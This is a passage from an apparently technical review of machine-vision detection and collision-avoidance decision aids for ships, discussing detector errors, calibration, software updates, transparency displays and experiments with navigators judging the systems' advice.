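2. A neural network picks out anything floating on the surface. It learned to do this from images in which people had marked the objects.
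3. The network assigns each object to a class, such as buoy, ship, sailing boat or person overboard. If it detects something but is unsure of the class, the label is "Hazard".
4. The software tracks the object and estimates its distance from the height of the camera, the position of the horizon and a motion sensor.
5. It combines the object's size, distance and bearing into a threat level, which determines whether an alarm sounds.

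The system works alongside radar and AIS but does not merge their data with its own. Vision Systems Design's *Nautitech, Sea.AI GmbH Adding Machine Vision Safety Features to Seafaring Sailboats* (2025) mentions merging the data as a possible future enhancement. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) reviews several research systems that already show a vessel's picture and its AIS identity together.

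Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, publish the formulas for combining all three sources. They tested their system on 135 minutes of recordings from a ship sailing among the islands off Zhoushan, China. NavEYE first pairs radar echoes with AIS broadcasts by comparing position, speed and course. It then averages each pair, with the aim of favouring radar at short range and AIS further away. (The constants in the paper would give AIS more than 99.9% of the weight at any distance, which does not fit that aim.)

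Next, NavEYE matches the combined tracks with the boxes its detector draws around ships in the camera image. A box's distance from the centre line gives a bearing, and its height in the image gives a rough range. The supervisor sees live video with a label over each ship giving its identity number, position, speed, course and collision risk. The box is blue if the ship will pass safely and orange if it might not. A chart shows AIS contacts as yellow circles and radar contacts as green ones.

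Only the detector learned its behaviour from data. Engineers wrote the rules for pairing, averaging and matching, so a wrong label over a ship can come from the detector or these rules.

The hand-written rules can also hide a fault. When AIS or radar drops out, NavEYE blends the old track into the remaining source over a few seconds. In a simulated loss of AIS, this cut the jump in a ship's position from 210 metres to 23. The smoother track was also more accurate, but a jump can alert a supervisor to a lost source. *Royal Majesty*'s officers missed their GPS failure partly because it caused no jump. A display that smooths tracks needs another way to show that a source has been lost.

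### Behaviour that nobody specified

Engineers can state a radar's range and beam width in advance. They train a neural network to recognize boats by choosing examples for it to learn from, rather than by writing down what counts as a boat, and then measure how well it does.

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on the examples it learns from. Liu and colleagues tested a small network, with 2.6 million adjustable numbers, that had been trained on a general collection of photographs. They measured its average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the ships and draws fewer false boxes. The network scored 58% on their ship images, and 91% after further training on pictures of ships. A specification that gave only the network's name and size would be the same for both versions.

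Sensors that navigators already know, such as radar, are also starting to use learned software. Kongsberg (2024) describes SeaAware AR, whose neural networks interpret raw radar data as well as camera images and handle noise and false echoes without extensive manual tuning. An experienced navigator knows what sea clutter looks like on a radar screen and that suppressing it can also remove a small boat. That knowledge may not apply to a network that has learned from data which echoes to discard.

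### Errors that depend on the scene

Everyone expects a camera to do worse in fog. Other influences on its performance are harder to guess, and one of them is how many pixels an object covers. NavEYE's camera takes images 1,920 pixels wide with a field of view of about 63 degrees, which works out as follows:

width in pixels ≈ 1,572 × width of object / distance

A boat five metres long, seen side-on from one nautical mile away, spans about four pixels. If the software first shrinks the image to 640 pixels, as most of the detectors in the comparison did, the boat spans little more than one. At the same distance, a ferry 62 metres long and 14 metres wide spans 53 pixels side-on but only 12 when it is heading straight for the camera.

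At night, small objects often fill only a few pixels, and marineforum reports that the systems cannot always distinguish a person in the water from interference. BSH also found in field tests that waves, rain and spray could hide the light on a lifesaving device, so it might be visible for only a split second.

Waves also affect distance estimates. NavEYE's camera is 12.5 metres above the water. From there, on a flat sea, an object one nautical mile (1,852 metres) away lies only 0.39 degrees below the horizontal. If the software is wrong about the camera's tilt by 0.1 degrees, the object will seem to be either 1,470 or 2,500 metres away. SEA.AI's motion sensor and horizon detection should reduce such errors, but the horizon has to be visible.

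NavEYE matched camera boxes to the right tracks 97% of the time in open water, 80% in ports and anchorages and 75% in narrow channels. Ships in a channel often lie one behind another on nearly the same bearing, which makes them easy to confuse, though a navigator would probably expect the crowded port to be harder. If NavEYE swaps two ships, the supervisor sees a real ship with another ship's name, course and warning colour. Liu and colleagues also used different settings for each type of water, so a working system would have to identify which type it was in.

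Engineers can explain the trouble in the channel because they wrote the matching rules, but they often can't explain in the same way why a network missed a particular boat. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf, in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, worry that this opacity, together with gaps and biases in the training data, casts doubt on how well learned systems will work in unfamiliar waters. NavEYE's recordings contain no fog, rain or strong backlight, so its results don't show how well it would work in those conditions.

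### Missed boats on a night passage

A hypothetical camera system shows how a good average can mislead. All the figures are invented. Its maker tests it on 1,000 encounters and counts how often it detects the other craft early enough to avoid it:

| Craft | Encounters | Detected in time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vessels by day | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| Small craft by day | 300 | 291 | 97% |
| Lit vessels at night | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |
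| Small unlit craft at night | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 975 | 97.5% |

The maker can truthfully advertise a detection rate of 97.5%. One night, the ship passes 30 lit vessels and 10 small unlit craft. A supervisor who applies the advertised rate to all 40 will expect one miss. The expected number is:

30 × 0.025 + 10 × 0.40 = 4.75

Four of these misses are unlit boats. A supervisor who has worked only by day will make an even less accurate estimate, because daytime experience suggests a 3% miss rate for small craft, or 0.3 boats in ten. The belief that the system finds small boats is correct by day, and hundreds of encounters have confirmed it.

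Working at night won't necessarily correct the belief. By day, a supervisor can notice on the video that a boat has no box around it. At night, the supervisor may not see the boat either, and it usually passes without incident, so the log of the passage would show about 35 detections and no known misses.

Radar should find some of the boats that the camera misses. Suppose it misses 30% of small unlit craft. If the two sensors' misses were independent, 12% of the boats, or 1.2 of the ten, would escape both. But a low, small boat is hard for either sensor to detect, so the two will tend to miss the same boats. At worst, the camera would also miss all three boats that the radar misses.

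The 60% figure is made up and is not an estimate for any product. Thermal cameras can detect an unlit boat, and BSH thought automatic detection was especially useful to the crew at night.

### Which errors people can learn to predict

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested what makes an AI's errors easy to learn. Participants recruited online inspected objects on a simulated assembly line, where an AI named Marvin recommended whether to call each object defective. They could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made sense only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Participants had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

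One participant's record shows how slowly this can happen. Marvin was wrong about small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the participant stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice about small blue ones. The participant made most of their mistakes before round 45 and seemed to realise only later that colour was irrelevant.

Participants scored higher when one combination of features, such as red and square, predicted all of Marvin's errors than when two did. They scored lower when the objects had more features to consider. They improved steadily when Marvin was wrong only about objects of a certain kind, even if it was sometimes right about those objects. When it was wrong about 85% of those objects and 15% of the others, participants barely improved, and only about half of them chose correctly.

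The payments may explain part of that last result. In the inconsistent condition, accepting Marvin's advice about the other objects earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions. Participants had little reason to learn when to trust the advice. To remove careless participants, Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter, which probably makes the errors look easier to learn than they were.

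"Small, unlit and at night" is about as simple as Marvin's rules, so supervisors could probably remember it. But Marvin's partners found out after every choice whether they had been right, whereas a supervisor may never hear about an unlit boat that the system missed. Telling supervisors about the weakness is likely to work better than waiting for them to discover it.

Later research supports the general point that an AI's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) cites several studies in which a less accurate AI made a better partner, or in which equally accurate AIs differed in how much they helped, and it lists the predictability of mistakes among the reasons. But *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) still reported that little research had compared different patterns of error. The advice to make errors simple and consistent therefore rests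 on few experiments, and Bansal's used coloured shapes instead of ships.

### What a confidence score means

Many detectors give each detection a confidence score. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the detector is right, so that, for example, 90% of the detections with a score of 0.9 are correct.

A score can be calibrated on average and still mislead. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 objects a score of 0.9, 900 of them by day and 100 at night. If it is right about 830 of the daytime objects and 70 of the night-time objects, it is right 90% of the time overall, which matches the score. But at night, a score of 0.9 means only a 70% chance of being right. A supervisor who had learned to trust the score by day would trust it too much at night.

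Average precision, the usual measure of a detector's quality, does not show whether the detector's scores match its accuracy. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Liu and colleagues' best detector reached 94%, but the paper doesn't report a calibration test. BSH expects the International Maritime Organization to discuss what level of average precision is acceptable for autonomous ships. A minimum level would not ensure calibrated scores or good detection of unlit boats.

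Calibration also applies only to objects that the detector has found. A missed boat has no score, however good the calibration is.

SEA.AI's "Hazard" label expresses doubt without a number. That may be wise, because research cited by Bansal and colleagues shows that people have trouble interpreting statements of probability. The threat level is easier to misread, because it sounds as if it might include the system's confidence. The company says the level depends on an object's size, distance and bearing, so a large object close ahead should score highly even if the network classifies it with low confidence.

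### After a software update

SEA.AI's app displays a message when a software update is available. The user clicks "Yes", and the system restarts within several minutes. The *SEA.AI 2024 Commercial Brochure* (2024) describes the product as "constantly gaining performance with each software update". Performance may improve on average, but supervisors also need to know whether the system still fails in the situations where they have learned to expect it to.

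*Beyond Accuracy* summarises an earlier experiment on this question by several of the same researchers. They defined an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They found that a more accurate update could make the human and AI perform worse together if its compatibility was low.

Suppose an old version handles 900 of 1,000 encounters correctly, and a supervisor has learned to recognise and check the other 100. An update raises the score to 940 by correcting 80 of the old failures, but it introduces 40 failures in encounters that the old version handled well. It still handles 860 of the original 900 correctly, a compatibility of about 96%. The system now fails 60 times instead of 100, but the supervisor catches only the 20 old failures that remain, so the number of uncaught failures rises from zero to 40.

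Overall scores would not show this. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, two generations of one detector family scored 91.2% and 91.0% after training on ships. An engineer who replaced one with the other could not tell from those figures whether both missed the same vessels.

A supervisor ashore would also have to remember which version each ship was running if the crews or owners of several ships accepted updates at different times. The ships might carry the same product and show the same symbols on the screen, yet differ in which boats they fail to detect.

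### Remedies, and whether anyone has tested them

Showing the raw video beside the detections lets a supervisor check what is inside a detection box. This should help most with false alarms and less with missed objects, which people may miss too. In one of BSH's sea trials, a buoy was hard to make out even for an observer concentrating on the screen. BSH bases its support for automatic detection on observations like this, and its report does not describe a comparison of crews working with and without the boxes.

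The video isn't an independent check on detection either, because salt on the lens spoils both. Avikus' *Autonomous navigation and collision avoidance* requires a certified officer to remain on the bridge while the company's navigation system is steering, and that officer, unlike a supervisor ashore, can look out of the window.

Designers can also mark what the camera covers. NavEYE draws the camera's field of view as a sector on the chart, so that a supervisor does not take an absence of boxes astern to mean clear water. The sector may need to change after dark. Maritime Professional describes Groke Pro as combining a 225-degree daylight camera with a 180-degree infrared one. If both point straight ahead, the infrared view ends at the ship's beam, while the daylight view extends 22.5 degrees further back on each side. A vessel approaching from that area on the starboard side is crossing,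 not overtaking, and the ship normally has to give way to it. Groke Pro also uses radar and AIS, but a supervisor should know that the infrared camera does not cover that area.

Manuals usually cover such limits only in general terms. Raymarine's *System limitations* warns of blind spots, poor light and dirty cameras, but a supervisor can't learn from a manual that the lens is dirty now, as they could from a live indicator.

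*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. SEA.AI already does some of this by giving the Sentry's maximum range as 7,500 metres for a sailing boat and 700 metres for a person in the water. But the company says only that detection "may be somewhat reduced" in heavy rain, thick fog or high waves, even though a supervisor needs a figure for those conditions more than for clear weather.

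Engineers can check calibration on recorded voyages, separately for day and night and for different sizes of craft. That would show whether the scores are accurate, but not whether seeing them helps supervisors make better decisions. NavEYE's evaluation similarly measured the software's accuracy, not what anyone understood from the display.

Bansal and colleagues recommend training each update to avoid errors in cases where users have learned to trust the old version. Release notes could also list the kinds of encounter in which the new version does worse. The paper's experiments support the reasoning behind both ideas, but do not show that a navigator who reads such a note will remember it on watch. An owner could find out fairly cheaply by replaying recorded night passages to supervisors before and after an update and asking them each time which boats the system would miss.

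## Transparent collision avoidance: tests with navigators

When a camera system misses a boat, the collision-avoidance subsystem plans its next turn as if the boat were not there. A supervisor might catch the mistake if the display showed what the ship has detected and what it is about to do. Koen van de Merwe, who works for the Norwegian ship-certification company DNV, has probably made the fullest attempt to find out whether such displays help. For the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe reviewed earlier experiments, worked out with navigators what a supervisor needs to see, turned the result into a display and tested it.

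*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, selected from 1,714 search results. None were about ships, nine were military, and 12 used students or other non-experts. Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness and found either an improvement or no effect. Workload rose in only two.

Van de Merwe and colleagues call these results promising. But they report that licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room detected fewer deviations in the process when separate displays showed them what the plant's automation was doing. Perhaps the extra displays drew attention away from the plant.

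### From a list of needs to layers

To find out what a supervisor of collision avoidance needs to know, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators, using the same kind of goal-directed task analysis that Han and colleagues used for the engine room. The resulting list was also too long to display all at once.

Van de Merwe sorted the list with a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. It divides any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers had used the model to choose how far to automate each stage. Van de Merwe (2023), in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, uses it to choose what the system should show, with the stages renamed for collision avoidance:

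| Original stage | In collision avoidance | What the stage produces |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire | condition detection | a list of detected objects |
| Analyse | condition analysis | a picture of the risks |
| Decide | action planning | a planned manoeuvre |
| Act | action control | the manoeuvre itself |

An autonomous ship works from raw inputs through analysis to a decision, but the display starts with the decision. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) argues that supervisors first want to know whether the system can avoid the collision. They can then work backwards to the analysis and, if necessary, to the raw inputs. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (2023) therefore makes the decision and planned action the minimum that a supervisor should see.

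The last stage has no layer of its own, on the grounds that it involves no information processing, only execution. This omission may be a mistake, because *Manawanui*'s officers had a sound enough plan but needed to see that the thrusters were not carrying it out.

### One crossing, layer by layer

Van de Merwe and colleagues illustrate the layers with a head-on meeting on a radar screen. The following crossing is hypothetical, but its display uses the same kinds of symbols.

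A ship is heading due north at 12 knots. A cargo ship 5.7 nautical miles away, 45 degrees on the starboard bow, is heading due west at the same speed. If neither alters course, they will collide in 20 minutes. Under the COLREGs, the northbound ship must give way because the cargo ship is on its starboard side. A fishing boat is stopped three miles away, 60 degrees on the starboard bow. The system plans an immediate 30-degree turn to starboard. The cargo ship will then pass ahead at a distance of 1.5 miles, and the turning ship will clear the fishing boat by the same distance.

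- The decision layer draws the planned track for the next 18 minutes, in three steps of six minutes, and adds the letters GW for "give way". A panel beside the radar picture gives the present course and speed (000 degrees, 12 knots) and the next ones (030 degrees, 12 knots).
- The analysis layer colours the cargo ship red because it is on a collision course, and the fishing boat orange because it matters during the turn. Labels give the type of vessel and encounter. A ring around the ship marks the directions in which it can manoeuvre, and tables list details of the other vessels and the factors that determined a safe speed.
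- The detection layer puts a green circle around every object the system has found, with a first classification of each, and shows the status of the sensors.

A supervisor can tell from these layers what the system took into account, but not why it chose 30 degrees over 40. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap with contrastive explanations in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*

The analysis layer also depends on the system computing quantities a navigator would recognise, such as the closest approach of each vessel. A planner with hand-written rules normally computes these, but a learned planner that goes straight from sensor data to a new course might have nothing to show in that layer.

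### What 34 navigators understood

The experiment followed in 2024. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision-avoidance system showed them in 16 traffic situations with two levels of complexity. In the design work behind the experiment, a situation was complex if obstacles limited where the ship could go.

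The display had four levels of transparency, which varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. (A minimum layer with two optional ones gives four combinations, which may be how the levels arose.)

More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic lowered situation awareness, raised workload and slowed understanding at every level of transparency, except that transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on level 2 situation awareness (comprehension).

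These results are useful, particularly because the participants were navigators. Some improvement at level 2 was almost bound to appear, though, because it concerned how well navigators understood the system's reasoning, which they had to guess unless the display showed it. The finding about workload seems more informative, because a crowded display could easily have made the task harder.

Van de Merwe and colleagues warn against applying the design to urgent situations. Reading the system's reasoning is probably worthwhile for a supervisor who has several minutes, as Porathe envisages, but a ferry supervisor with 20 seconds should perhaps see only the planned track.

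The experiment's scenarios were also fairly simple. The ship was never in conflict with more than one vessel at a time, and the team left out bad weather and technical failures. A supervisor's help matters most when such complications arise.

### Why navigators want to see the future

Madsen's first experiments showed participants much less information. In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) told seven final-year student officers, all with at least two years at sea, that they were supervising eight ships from a remote operations centre. When a red flag alerted them to a ship, they had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre. The electronic chart showed a suggested route, which the autopilot would follow unless they intervened. The students thought an AI had produced the routes, but an experienced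 navigator had drawn them all in advance.

The students rated their understanding of how the system reached its suggestions at 59 out of 100. They explained that a suggestion was usually obvious from the traffic and the COLREGs. That is, they understood the route because they would have chosen a similar one, and they learned little about the system from it.

Five of the seven said this became much harder when more than one ship was involved. A line on a chart shows where a ship will go, but not where the other ships will be when it gets there. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard, and the students read the suggested route as a turn to port that would pass ahead of both. It actually passed astern of the first ship before turning to port to keep further away from the second.

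All seven asked for a way to fast-forward the situation and see how it would turn out. Four wanted to know which COLREGs rules the system had applied, and three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, as van de Merwe's analysis layer does.

*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) later tested layers made of labels, diagrams and simulations, this time with both students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 awareness (projection), but SAGAT measurements did not show improved awareness at every level. Participants also showed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

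Navigators consistently want to see ahead, although preference is weak evidence that a layer works. In *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022), 19 Swedish navigators used a commercial Wärtsilä product that suggests changes of course or speed and can play the manoeuvre forward on the chart. They valued it mainly for visualising how traffic might develop, which most navigators find difficult.

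The product's forecasts assume that other ships will keep their course and speed. In the hypothetical crossing, the forecast distance from the cargo ship is 1.5 miles, but the actual distance would be 0.4 miles if the cargo ship's officer slowed to 6 knots just as the turn began. In Aylward and colleagues' simulator, participants steered all three of the ships that met, so the assumption failed whenever one of them reacted to another. An animated forecast can look equally convincing whether or not the assumption holds, so supervisors need to know about the assumption beforehand, as part of their mental model of the planner.

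Passivity is a problem only when the system's plan is bad, because a supervisor who leaves a good plan alone is doing the job properly. An experiment can distinguish proper supervision from a failure to supervise only if the system is sometimes wrong and the researchers count how often people stop it.

### Understanding the system and catching its mistakes

Suppose, in the crossing example, a becalmed yacht lies two miles from the ship, 30 degrees on the starboard bow, and the perception system has not detected it. The planned turn would point the ship straight at the yacht, and the ship would reach it in ten minutes.

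A supervisor who reads all three layers can correctly say which vessel the ship is giving way to, why it is turning to starboard and where it will be in six minutes. Those answers would earn full marks in a test of understanding, but the supervisor may still let the ship hit the yacht because the answers accurately describe a plan that is wrong.

How easily a supervisor can catch an error depends on the stage at which it occurs:

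| Error | What the layers show | What the supervisor has to add |
|---|---|---|
| The planner chooses to turn to port | a track that crosses ahead of the cargo ship | knowledge of the COLREGs |
| The analysis ranks the fishing boat as the main danger | red on the wrong vessel | an independent judgement of the risk |
| Perception misses the yacht | no green circle where the yacht is | raw radar, video or a report from another ship |
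| The gyrocompass is three degrees out | a consistent picture, perhaps with every sensor marked as working | the knowledge that perception depends on the heading |

When the error lies further back, the layers show less of it and the supervisor depends more on a mental model of the subsystems. This is a drawback of putting the decision first, because a supervisor who stops at the minimum layer in the last two cases sees a turn that looks reasonable.

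Van de Merwe's experiment tested navigators' understanding, because their task was to interpret the system. Madsen's 2025 study also mainly tested understanding, although its observation about passivity relates to the other question.

Madsen's study with seven students could have tested whether they caught the system's mistakes. In four of the eight scenarios, the system suggested a deliberately inferior route, though not one that would have caused a collision. But Madsen and colleagues report the students' opinions of the system, not how many of the inferior routes they rejected. Two students said no when asked whether any suggestion had been misleading. On average, the students rated the system's trustworthiness at 58 out of 100 and their comfort in relying on it for critical decisions at 44. The lower comfort rating suggests some caution, but it doesn't show whether the students were cautious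 about the four inferior routes.

Studies outside shipping provide some evidence that transparency can help people catch a system's mistakes. In one experiment covered by van de Merwe and colleagues' review, people using a more transparent system accepted more of its correct proposals and rejected more of its incorrect ones. A similar study confirmed the result.

### A confidence figure that made no difference

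The clearest maritime test of whether people reject wrong advice used students at their own computers. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg reported it briefly in *When Transparency Fails* (2022) and more fully in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025).

Fifty-six psychology students each steered a simulated ship through 40 short encounters with one other vessel. After 16 seconds, an aid named Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or not turning. The student then had eight seconds to pause the scene and choose a manoeuvre, and received a score at the end of each encounter. Of the 32 recommendations to turn, 24 were correct and eight were wrong. Half of the students also saw Caskade's confidence in its advice as a percentage.

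| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| With the confidence figure | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Without it | 74.5% | 51.3% |

The confidence figure had no significant effect on how often students followed the advice, how far apart the ships passed or how much students said they trusted Caskade. Students who saw the figure followed more of the wrong advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the reported standard errors, the true effect could lie between an 8-point reduction and a 26-point increase. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that a confidence figure helps people catch mistakes, but it doesn't show that the figure does harm either.

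The design of the figure may explain why it did so little:

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 |

The confidence figure was higher when the aid was more accurate, but it varied much less than the aid's real accuracy. It was too low for the easy encounters and too high for the hard ones. Even at the lowest confidence, the advice was right more often than wrong, so a student with no other information would have done best to ignore the figure and follow every recommendation. That student would have turned the right way 24 times out of 32, compared with 22 for one who did the opposite of the advice in all the hard encounters.

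A supervisor can use a confidence score to decide when to check, but needs other information to do the checking. The students had only eight seconds and little information beyond the moving ships. A navigator with radar, a chart and several minutes might make better use of the same warning. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that pictures of where each manoeuvre would lead, or a simple comparison of the passing distances, might help more.

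The definition of wrong advice is also a problem. Caskade's recommendations combined safety, efficiency and the collision regulations. At their closest, the ships passed 56 to 58 pixels apart when students followed wrong advice, but only about 21 pixels apart when students rejected it. If the advice had been dangerous, rejecting it should have increased the distance. The experiment seems to have measured whether students noticed a departure from Caskade's own scoring formula, rather than whether they noticed an impending collision.

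### Awareness or mental models?

The experiments with the layers measured situation awareness, not mental models, as van de Merwe, following Endsley, defines these terms. Participants answered questions about the encounter in front of them, with help from a display designed for that purpose. They might have scored just as well without learning anything useful for the next encounter.

To measure mental models, researchers could have navigators practise for a few days, some with the layers and some without. They could then show both groups new encounters without the layers, including some that the system handles badly, and ask what the system will do. If the group that had practised with the layers made better predictions, they would have learned something lasting from the transparency. They might instead do worse, because people who can always look up an answer have less reason to remember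 it.

Pharmer's experiments come closer to measuring mental models, though indirectly. Students followed Caskade's advice in 81% of the easy encounters, 73% of the moderate ones and 64% of the hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues infer that students had learned from their scores that the aid was less reliable in hard encounters. If so, they had formed a rough but correct idea of where it failed. But students may have preferred their own guess whenever it looked as good as Caskade's turn, and the paper does not compare early encounters with later ones to check for learning.

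In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers tried to improve the mental model directly by telling 72 students beforehand that Caskade took the collision regulations into account along with safety and efficiency. The students then followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, even though turning left went against the rule they had learned. The figure had been 48% in the version tested in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020).

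That fits the National Academies' view that busy people need to learn how a system works before they use it. However, this is only a comparison between two studies, and according to the later paper, the aid had changed as well as the instructions. The students who got the instructions had learned what the aid considers but were still not good at telling when it was wrong. They followed 72% of its correct recommendations to turn and 68% of its wrong ones.

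It is the testers who learn when such systems fail. In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) describe test software that runs a navigation system through many simulated encounters, then uses the results to generate more of the kind the system handles badly. They argue that human testers who work closely with these cases build a detailed mental model of the system's capabilities and limits, even though independent testers may not see its internal workings.

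This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it suggests an inexpensive form of training. By the time a ship enters service, its testers should have a collection of encounters that the system handled badly. Supervisors could practise predicting how the system responds in these encounters. They might also practise ashore with a copy of the ship's decision system, but far fewer of those cases would be failures.

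## Explaining a manoeuvre: contrastive explanations and opaque planners

In a study from April 2026, Jose and colleagues try to give supervisors the reasons that transparency layers leave out. Their contrastive explanations compare the planned manoeuvre with one the supervisor might have expected. The researchers chose this form because, according to social science research, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else.

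### Comparing costs

The planner in the study is automated but not learned. Every five seconds it simulates a set of possible trajectories, each of which changes the autopilot's course and speed by a fixed amount, and works out seven costs for each one. The costs cover collision risk, compliance with the COLREGs, transitions in behaviour, departures from the planned speed and course, and changes from the previous speed and course. The total cost of a trajectory t is their sum:

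C(t) = f₁(t) + f₂(t) + … + f₇(t)

The planner proposes the trajectory p with the lowest total. To explain the proposal, the software takes an alternative trajectory a and calculates how much p gains over it on each cost:

gain on cost i = fᵢ(a) − fᵢ(p)

It then identifies the cost with the largest gain. The gains add up to the difference between the two totals, so if the alternative has a higher total cost, at least one gain must be positive.

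The software explains the proposed manoeuvre by comparing it with the original route and with the best-scoring trajectory that has some characteristic a navigator might ask about, such as a turn to port or a lower speed. Jose and colleagues picked the characteristic for each encounter by hand.

A raw cost would mean little to a navigator, so the software translates it into a familiar measure and inserts that into a prewritten sentence. For example, it expresses collision risk as the closest distance to the other vessel, and the COLREGs cost as a rule number.

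Supervisors need time to read all this, so the software simulates the encounter and explains the planner's first departure from the autopilot's course or speed before it happens. The explanation therefore covers a predicted decision, and the planner may decide differently if another ship turns in the meantime.

### A worked example

This example reuses the hypothetical crossing from the discussion of transparency layers. A ship is heading north at 12 knots, a cargo ship is crossing from starboard on a collision course, and a fishing boat is stopped three nautical miles away, 60 degrees on the starboard bow. The planner proposes a 30-degree turn to starboard, and the supervisor wonders about turning to port. All costs below are invented, and any not in the table are zero.

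| Cost | Original route | 30° to starboard (proposed) | 30° to port | Gain over original route | Gain over port turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 100 | 14 | 10 | 86 | −4 |
| COLREGs | 30 | 0 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| Departure from planned course | 0 | 9 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Change from previous course | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Total | 130 | 28 | 49 | 102 | 21 |

Compared with the original route, the proposed turn gains most on collision risk. Compared with the port turn, it gains most on the COLREGs, because a ship that turned to port would cross ahead of a vessel it has to give way to. The supervisor might read:

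- "Original route: collision with cargo ship. Proposed turn passes at 1.5 nautical miles."
- "Port turn: breaks Rule 15."

The same method could explain why the ship turns 30 degrees and not 40. After a 40-degree turn, it would pass the cargo ship at 1.9 miles, but the fishing boat at 1.0 mile instead of 1.5.

### Four officers and sixteen decisions

Jose and colleagues showed the explanations to four experienced officers, all with current or former management-level certificates. Each officer watched videos of four simulated encounters on a ferry route in calm weather and decided whether to accept or decline the planner's proposal. They could pause and rewind the videos.

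| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One vessel | 4 | 0 |
| 2. One vessel | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Two vessels, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
| 4. Two vessels, both crossing | 3 | 1 |

In the third encounter, three officers declined the planner's proposal because they wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the COLREGs. Navigators sometimes do this, but the planner had no radio and could not propose such a manoeuvre. A contrastive explanation can compare only trajectories that the planner is able to simulate, so it could not compare the proposal with what these officers had in mind. However, one participant said that seeing the alternative had made it easier to accept the proposal in this encounter.

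Afterwards, the officers rated the explanations on six scales from 0 to 10. They found the explanations useful for supervising the planner and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less certain that the explanations gave them enough information to accept or decline a manoeuvre, perhaps partly because the display lacked the radar plotting tools and camera images that navigators normally have.

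The ratings also suggested that the explanations added to the officers' workload. One officer paid little attention to them in the first encounter because "I could look at the trajectory to understand". Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues therefore suggest showing explanations on demand. Three of the four officers also wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One of them might have skipped the slower-speed option, since a participant remarked that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision unless they have to.

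Jose and colleagues caution that the officers may have liked the explanations partly because they were new. The study also could not show that explanations improve supervision, because no officer worked without them and the researchers did not score the decisions as right or wrong.

### What the sentence leaves out

In the worked example, the port turn has a slightly lower collision risk than the starboard turn. Both pass the cargo ship at 1.5 miles, but the port turn stays at least three miles from the fishing boat, while the starboard turn halves that distance. The supervisor may have been considering port for this reason, perhaps because the boat has nets out. The explanation "Breaks Rule 15" does not address that concern, and the method could not have mentioned it, because it includes only costs on which the proposed manoeuvre does better.

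The sentence also doesn't show how much the choice depends on the engineers' settings. If they had set the penalty for breaking Rule 15 at 3 instead of 25, the port turn's total would have been 27 and the planner would have chosen it. A supervisor can't tell from the rule number whether the decision was close. Showing the whole table would solve both problems, but the supervisor would have more to read.

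A perception error is harder to deal with. Jose and colleagues gave the planner perfect knowledge of the other vessels' positions, so there were no perception errors for their explanations to reveal. The explanations could not reveal one on a real ship either, because the software calculates them from the same list of objects as the manoeuvre. Suppose the ship has again failed to detect the becalmed yacht in the path of the proposed turn. The yacht adds nothing to the collision cost, so both sentences on the display stay the same. The port turn would have cleared the yacht by 1.7 miles, but the explanation, though accurate, gives the supervisor a reason to reject this safer manoeuvre.

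### Copying a planner that has no readable costs

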